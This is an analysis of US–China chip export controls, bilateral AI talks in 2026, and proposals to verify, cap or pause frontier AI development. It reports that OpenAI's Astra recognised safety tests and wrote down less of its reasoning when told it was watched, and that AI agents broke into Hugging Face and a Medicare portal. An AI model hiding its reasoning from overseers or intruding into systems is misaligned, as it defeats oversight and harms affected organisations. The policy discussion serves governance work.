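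American controls have probably sped up China's chipmaking, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without them. Anthropic points out that China launched its main industrial programmes for chips years before the October 2022 controls. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building up its own supply (reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

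If Bessent is right, selling China more chips would not stop it from making its own. But China would be unlikely to make concessions on AI in return for chips it does not want. However, Bessent favours tight controls, and the large number of licence applications suggests that many Chinese companies may want chips that their government would prefer they did not buy.

The shortages at Huawei suggest that controls on chipmaking machines affect China's supply more directly than controls on finished chips, which may even bring customers to Huawei. Marsh also prefers controls on machines but warns that they could eventually strengthen China's own equipment industry.

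### What Chinese developers say and do

Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

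Chinese officials and state media say that chip controls are futile, and Anthropic suspects they say so to influence American policy. Anthropic may be right, but developers who want chips or subsidies also have a reason to complain of shortages, and Anthropic chose which developers to cite.

The companies' actions are better evidence. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but Inc. Russia reports that it still trains them on Nvidia chips. Other companies rent chips abroad. IFP estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to the Hindustan Times article *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

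If the United States stopped both completely and China found no replacement, China would have about 60% of the compute it would otherwise have had. That would be a serious loss, closer to the example in which the controls hurt China a good deal. But enforcement will stop only part of the trade, and the estimate comes from an organisation that supports tighter controls.

### Chips in the talks of September to November 2026

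After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that the two governments had extended their trade truce by two months and seemed to have left technology restrictions for the next round of negotiations.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, American officials said that export controls were not up for negotiation. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expected Chinese officials to raise them anyway. It adds that Bessent had pressed for the rule on rented chips for months, but Trump's wish for good relations with Xi had helped to delay it.

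The United States announced the rule three days before the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. Xi said the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* took this as a reference to the controls. The public record does not show whether the presidents discussed chips in private.

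The rule did not stop the talks. Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

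The Cairo Review was therefore too pessimistic when it said that American policy would continue to "preclude" progress on safety. But the November commitments required neither country to stop training a model or admit an inspector, so they are poor evidence that China would do either while the controls continue.

China's restraint may not last either. China first imposed the minerals ban in December 2024 in response to American chip controls. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing still has a "re-escalation switch" if Washington's next move goes further. By early December 2026, the United States was warning that companies could lose assets in China under new Chinese regulations if they obeyed American export controls. China replied that the regulations did not target any country (Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*).

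The best evidence that controls can bring China to negotiate comes from trade. In November 2025 the United States suspended its restrictions on companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended its controls on rare earths in return. Chung supports export controls but dislikes this exchange. He says it gave front companies time to multiply and that trading controls away gives allies less reason to cooperate with the United States.

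His objection reveals a disagreement among supporters of controls. Those who see controls as preparation for an agreement must be willing to relax them at some point, while those who mainly want to preserve the American lead have no reason to. The United States also cannot use a concession it has already traded for rare earths to obtain limits on AI. Trump weakened the American position further when he suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once better ones exist, because China has little reason to make concessions for chips it expects to get anyway.

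Chung would rather rent computing power to Chinese companies than sell them chips. This would also suit people who want an agreement, because the United States could cut off a rental if China broke the agreement, but it cannot take back a chip once it is sold. The November rule, however, restricts large rentals abroad.

### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of controls should lose confidence in them if a Chinese company trained a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips and Huawei could make enough chips for others to do the same. They should also reconsider if the United States gained a one-year lead and its companies used that lead only to go faster, or if China left the AI talks over a new control and stayed away.

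Opponents of chip controls should reconsider if Huawei's output is still only a few per cent of Nvidia's at the end of 2027, despite China's heavy spending. They would have an even better reason to reconsider if China offered a major concession, such as inspections of its large data centres, in return for chips.

Marsh is unsure how much each government wants a deal, and the United States could learn something about this by making an offer. It could propose licensing more chips with built-in location checks if China agreed to let each country verify the other's large data centres. If China refused generous terms, it would seem either that the chip shortage was not hurting it much or that it did not trust the United States to keep its side. If American officials would not make the offer, their lead might already have made them less interested in a deal, as Marsh fears.

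## What has to be done at the same time

Most people who propose these first steps do not think they are enough, because a test can reveal a danger without obliging anyone to act on it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives OpenAI's Astra as an example. In safety tests, Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. No federal law required the company to delay the release.

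A lead over China also does nothing for safety unless someone uses it to make AI safer. Marsh asks how a country that had built such a lead would stop racing. It could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that might not be safe. China might see either coming and escalate, perhaps to war. The two governments could still make a deal at that point, but it would be harder to verify.

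### Talks with China

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

By 12 November the governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange methods of testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were still unsettled. It is unclear whether the dialogue's planned November session took place.

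The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said afterwards that both countries want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but at the summit he had promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. An agreement between the two countries therefore looks more likely under Trump than a treaty with an international inspectorate.

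The incident channel depends on the domestic first steps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. The governments then have to agree on which incidents to share. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the break-in would have fit Triolo's description but might not have fit Chan's.

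Neither trigger would have helped much with the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, because OpenAI did not know about it for at least six weeks. The US government cannot warn the Chinese government about an incident that no company has noticed or reported.

Such a channel has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But a channel works only if both sides respond. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

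Marsh's proposed first deal would go further than the channel. Each country would be open about its AI progress and let the other check its large data centres. He argues that this would lay the groundwork for later agreements without limiting what the United States can build.

Negotiators would have to decide what counts as large. If they chose 50 megawatts, a site just below that limit could run about 33,000 H200 chips, enough to complete a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 130 days. With a limit of 5 megawatts, an undeclared site would need more than three and a half years for the same run. The lower limit is much safer, but it would mean checking many more buildings and watching for small sites that work together.

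### Whether treaties work

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that an AI treaty would fail because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired them since. It argues that most American allies went without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and that the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan.

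The treaty's record is better than this suggests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Only North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined.

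This does not prove that the treaty was the cause. A country that did not want a bomb gave up little by signing, and American protection clearly mattered. But Washington used its power partly through the treaty. In the mid-1970s it pressed South Korea to ratify it and drop a plan to buy a French plant that could have supplied plutonium for weapons.

North Korea is a better example for the objection, and also a warning about monitoring. In 1992 inspectors found that the plutonium it had declared did not match their samples, but other governments still did not stop its first nuclear test 14 years later.

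The record of other arms treaties shows that inspections matter a great deal, though even good ones cannot keep a treaty alive once a party no longer wants to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The INF Treaty did have inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

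Free Beacon also argues that it is too late, because Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and no sensible leader would give up cyber tools while under attack. This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans hacking models, but a much weaker one against Marsh's deal, which would let both countries keep every model they have.

### Research on verification

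To make a deal on training, each country needs some assurance that the other is not hiding chips or using declared chips for forbidden work. A chip registry helps with hidden chips, and Marsh proposes his inference-only package for declared ones. He thinks AI companies will be powerful by the time governments want a deal and would fight any plan to unplug their chips, since that would cut off most of their revenue.

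He would pay for working prototypes with public money, try them in small American data centres, and then require new data centres to be ready for quick installation. An agreement would also need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, whom the government would have to train.

Such a device could restrict how much data can leave each rack of chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes a limit of about 100 kilobytes a second for a rack as powerful as 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ordinary use needs less. In late 2025, Google had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s, or 30,000 such racks, and processed 480 trillion text tokens a month. That is about 6,200 tokens, or roughly 20 kilobytes of text, per rack each second.

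Training a large model across many racks needs far more communication, because the racks must repeatedly share their corrections to the weights. With 5 × 10^11 weights and 2 bytes per correction, one full exchange transfers 10^12 bytes. At 10^5 bytes a second, this would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Even if engineers compressed the corrections a hundredfold, each exchange would take more than a day, and a thousand exchanges would take over three years.

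The limit does not stop one rack from training a small model by itself, or from generating attempts at problems that a company could use for reinforcement learning elsewhere. Verifiers could catch some forbidden work by taking a random sample of the rack's inputs, running them through the approved model on their own chips, and comparing the answers with the rack's. If 1% of a rack's answers came from something other than the approved model, checking 500 would expose at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Different chips can give slightly different answers to the same input, so verifiers would have to learn how much difference the chips alone can cause.

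These are problems for engineers, and waiting for diplomats will not solve them. IFP wants CAISSI and the industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium that would build prototypes and put them into use. The consortium would arrange:

- shared hardware on which government, companies and non-profits could test such devices
- prize competitions, which philanthropists would fund
- a data centre designed from the start so that outsiders can verify how its owner uses it.

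DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation would support longer-term research. The data centre is probably the most useful of these ideas. Chinese experts might not believe an American report on how well the devices work, but they could visit the data centre and try to cheat the devices themselves.

### Limits and their triggers

The proposals for limits range from moving some chips to other work to a ten-year halt, and they need very different kinds of monitoring.

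**Thresholds that move resources.** IFP's version of pacing uses such thresholds to prevent AI from advancing too quickly. IFP gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which was a large jump in cyberattack ability. Fully automated research might produce jumps of that size every week or even every day.

IFP also suggests that people who disagree about automated research could agree on a threshold. Someone who thinks AI will never speed up research that much would not expect the limit to apply. But nobody has set the thresholds, and officials would need reliable figures on automation and rates of improvement. They currently have voluntary disclosures and METR's study of one company.

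**A cap on research compute.** In November the AI Futures Project published a more definite plan. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to limit the share of their compute that goes into making models more capable. A company would:

1. log all the work on its chips
2. classify each job by whether it helps to make models more capable
3. publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

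In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on such research and 19% on serving customers. A cap would shift most of the compute above the limit to customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway phase of recursive self-improvement, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

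A limit on research set as a fixed percentage of a company's compute becomes less restrictive as the company buys more chips. Cutting research's share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute doubled every year, its researchers would have as much as before in just over two years.

The companies have logs, but they have not built this system of verified disclosure. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that the basic method is too easy to cheat, and argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research needs something similar, because a company could otherwise obey a rule on the chips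 that auditors see and break it on the rest.

A laboratory can take the compute for extra safety work from research or from customers, and it is not obvious that it should come from research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine this choice. Taking compute from customers early cut the chance of catastrophe to 51% when the chance at full speed was 75%, and to 14% when it was 25%. The best rule tested that also reduced research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any advance, so people who think a long delay is essential will not accept the comparison. The numbers also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured.

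**A limit on risk.** AI Futures Project's earlier post *How to pace the US frontier* proposes eventually limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, to perhaps 1% a month on average. That is frighteningly high. If three companies each ran a risk of 1% a month, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 17 months would be 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. The post acknowledges that the limit is high, and compares it with the one-in-a-billion limit that American aviation rules set for catastrophic failures per flight hour. It accepts such a high limit because it estimates the risk without one at 75%. No assessor today can reliably tell a risk of 1% a month from one of 3%.

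**California's caps and shutdown orders.** California's November report recommends emergency shutdown orders as well as a cap on recursive self-improvement. To issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

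These powers would come with new monitoring. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a duty to disclose how much compute a company uses to automate AI development, and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, down from 15 days. Companies would have to show that they can shut their models down. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. None of this is law yet. California receives some reports under SB 53, but an official could not tell from them whether a model was out of control at that moment.

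**Bans in Congress.** Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, and a growing number of members want to ban recursive self-improvement. Much would depend on how the law defines recursive self-improvement. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes it as a model designing its successor "without human input". If Congress used those words, a company could evade the ban by having an employee approve each step. A better definition would cover research that is mostly automated, but enforcing it would require inspectors who can read internal logs. Evaluators can currently read those logs only if a company lets them.

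Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of additional AI computing capacity. Officials could enforce the ban with building permits and satellite photographs, which they already have. But the ban would stop hospitals as well as researchers from getting more AI, and companies could go on automating research with their existing chips.

**The hardwired pause.** In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in producing chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley, explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Training needs certain operations that running a model doesn't, so designers can restrict those operations on the new chips. Some chips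 could have one model's weights built into the circuits. Owners would gradually retire their old chips.

The monitoring would focus on a few suppliers. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, also by members of the group, notes that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which each fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML relies on one German firm for mirrors. Anyone who cheated to go well beyond today's models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used to serve customers.

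This part is persuasive, but until owners retire their existing chips, the pause needs the same registry and data centre checks as any other agreement. Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, an old cluster could do about a thousand times as much useful training after ten years. Huawei already makes AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines, so the pause would not work without China's participation.

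Stricter proposals need even more monitoring. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes an agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Under the agreement, governments would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to declare those above 10^22. A single rack of 100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could reach 10^24 in under ten months, and satellites would not find a site that small.

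| Limit | Monitoring it needs | Whether that exists |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's thresholds | How much research AI does; how fast unreleased models improve | Partly, through voluntary access and disclosures |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | A full record of compute use, checked by auditors | Company logs only |
| A maximum level of risk | Reliable estimates of each company's risk | No |
| California's caps and shutdowns | Compute spent on automated research; fast incident reports; licensed auditors | Partly, under SB 53 |
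| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Inspection of internal research | Only where companies allow it |
| Hardwired pause | Chip factories and their suppliers; existing chips in every country | Suppliers are well known; there is no registry, and China has not agreed to checks |

### Do the first steps delay what is needed?

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation". Fist and colleagues write that their own strategy will be impossible to implement without preparation. Both claims can be true because they concern different measures. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's August post is to make companies use all their compute to serve outside customers for a while. An auditor who found any training run would know the company had broken the rule. The strategy from Fist and colleagues requires officials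 to tell dangerous research from useful research, which is far harder.

A blunt pause would cause problems that a better-prepared one could avoid. It would stop safety research that needs new training runs, and companies could stockpile data beforehand to use when the pause ended. IFP is also unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. Christiano expects advanced AI soon, so he reasonably sees that uncertainty as less of a reason to wait.

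California's experience gives some support to the fear of delay. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53, the compromise he signed in 2025, required only transparency. He ordered work on a shutdown power in September 2026, after the hacking incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state therefore lost about two years. SB 53 also does not explain much of his change of mind, since it probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

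Lawmakers can avoid repeating this by writing the trigger into the same law as the reporting duty. For example, a company whose model broke into another organisation's systems could have to stop training its successor until CAISSI or a court was satisfied with the repair. Officials could adjust the rule as they learned more. Wiblin expects the days after the next shock to matter most, and such a law would not depend on Congress staying calm during them.

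### Do the limits go too far?

Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The Free Beacon describes a unilateral slowdown as disarmament by a country already under attack.

These critics assume that China would keep the same pace if America slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives good reasons to doubt this. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers distil American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies produced less to copy, Chinese progress would slow too. The article concludes that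 limits on compute would shrink the American lead but not necessarily end it, and that longer safety testing before release might leave it roughly unchanged.

That conclusion depends on how well American companies guard their models. If Chinese spies can copy the weights of an unreleased model, holding back its release does not keep it from China. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that they are already doing this. Better security should therefore come before any long delay, and would be worthwhile even without a delay.

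A government could also use limits to punish companies it dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers this danger greater for limits on risk, which depend on assessors' judgement, than for a cap on compute, which applies the same percentage to everyone. After the administration's handling of Mythos, that is a real advantage of the cap, even though the cap ignores how careful each company is.

### What each first step makes possible

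| First step | Later measure | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on how companies use compute | A cap on research compute | Independent checks and a rule for classifying the work |
| Incident reporting | The US–China incident channel; emergency shutdown orders | An agreed threshold; legal authority to order a shutdown |
| A larger CAISSI | Thresholds for automated research | The thresholds, and someone with the power to enforce them |
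| Embedded evaluators | Auditors whom the government assigns | A legal right of access |
| Export control enforcement | Limits on making and selling chips that can train models | Cooperation from allies and China |
| A chip registry and location checks | Mutual checks on large data centres | A Chinese registry and a way to count Chinese-made chips |
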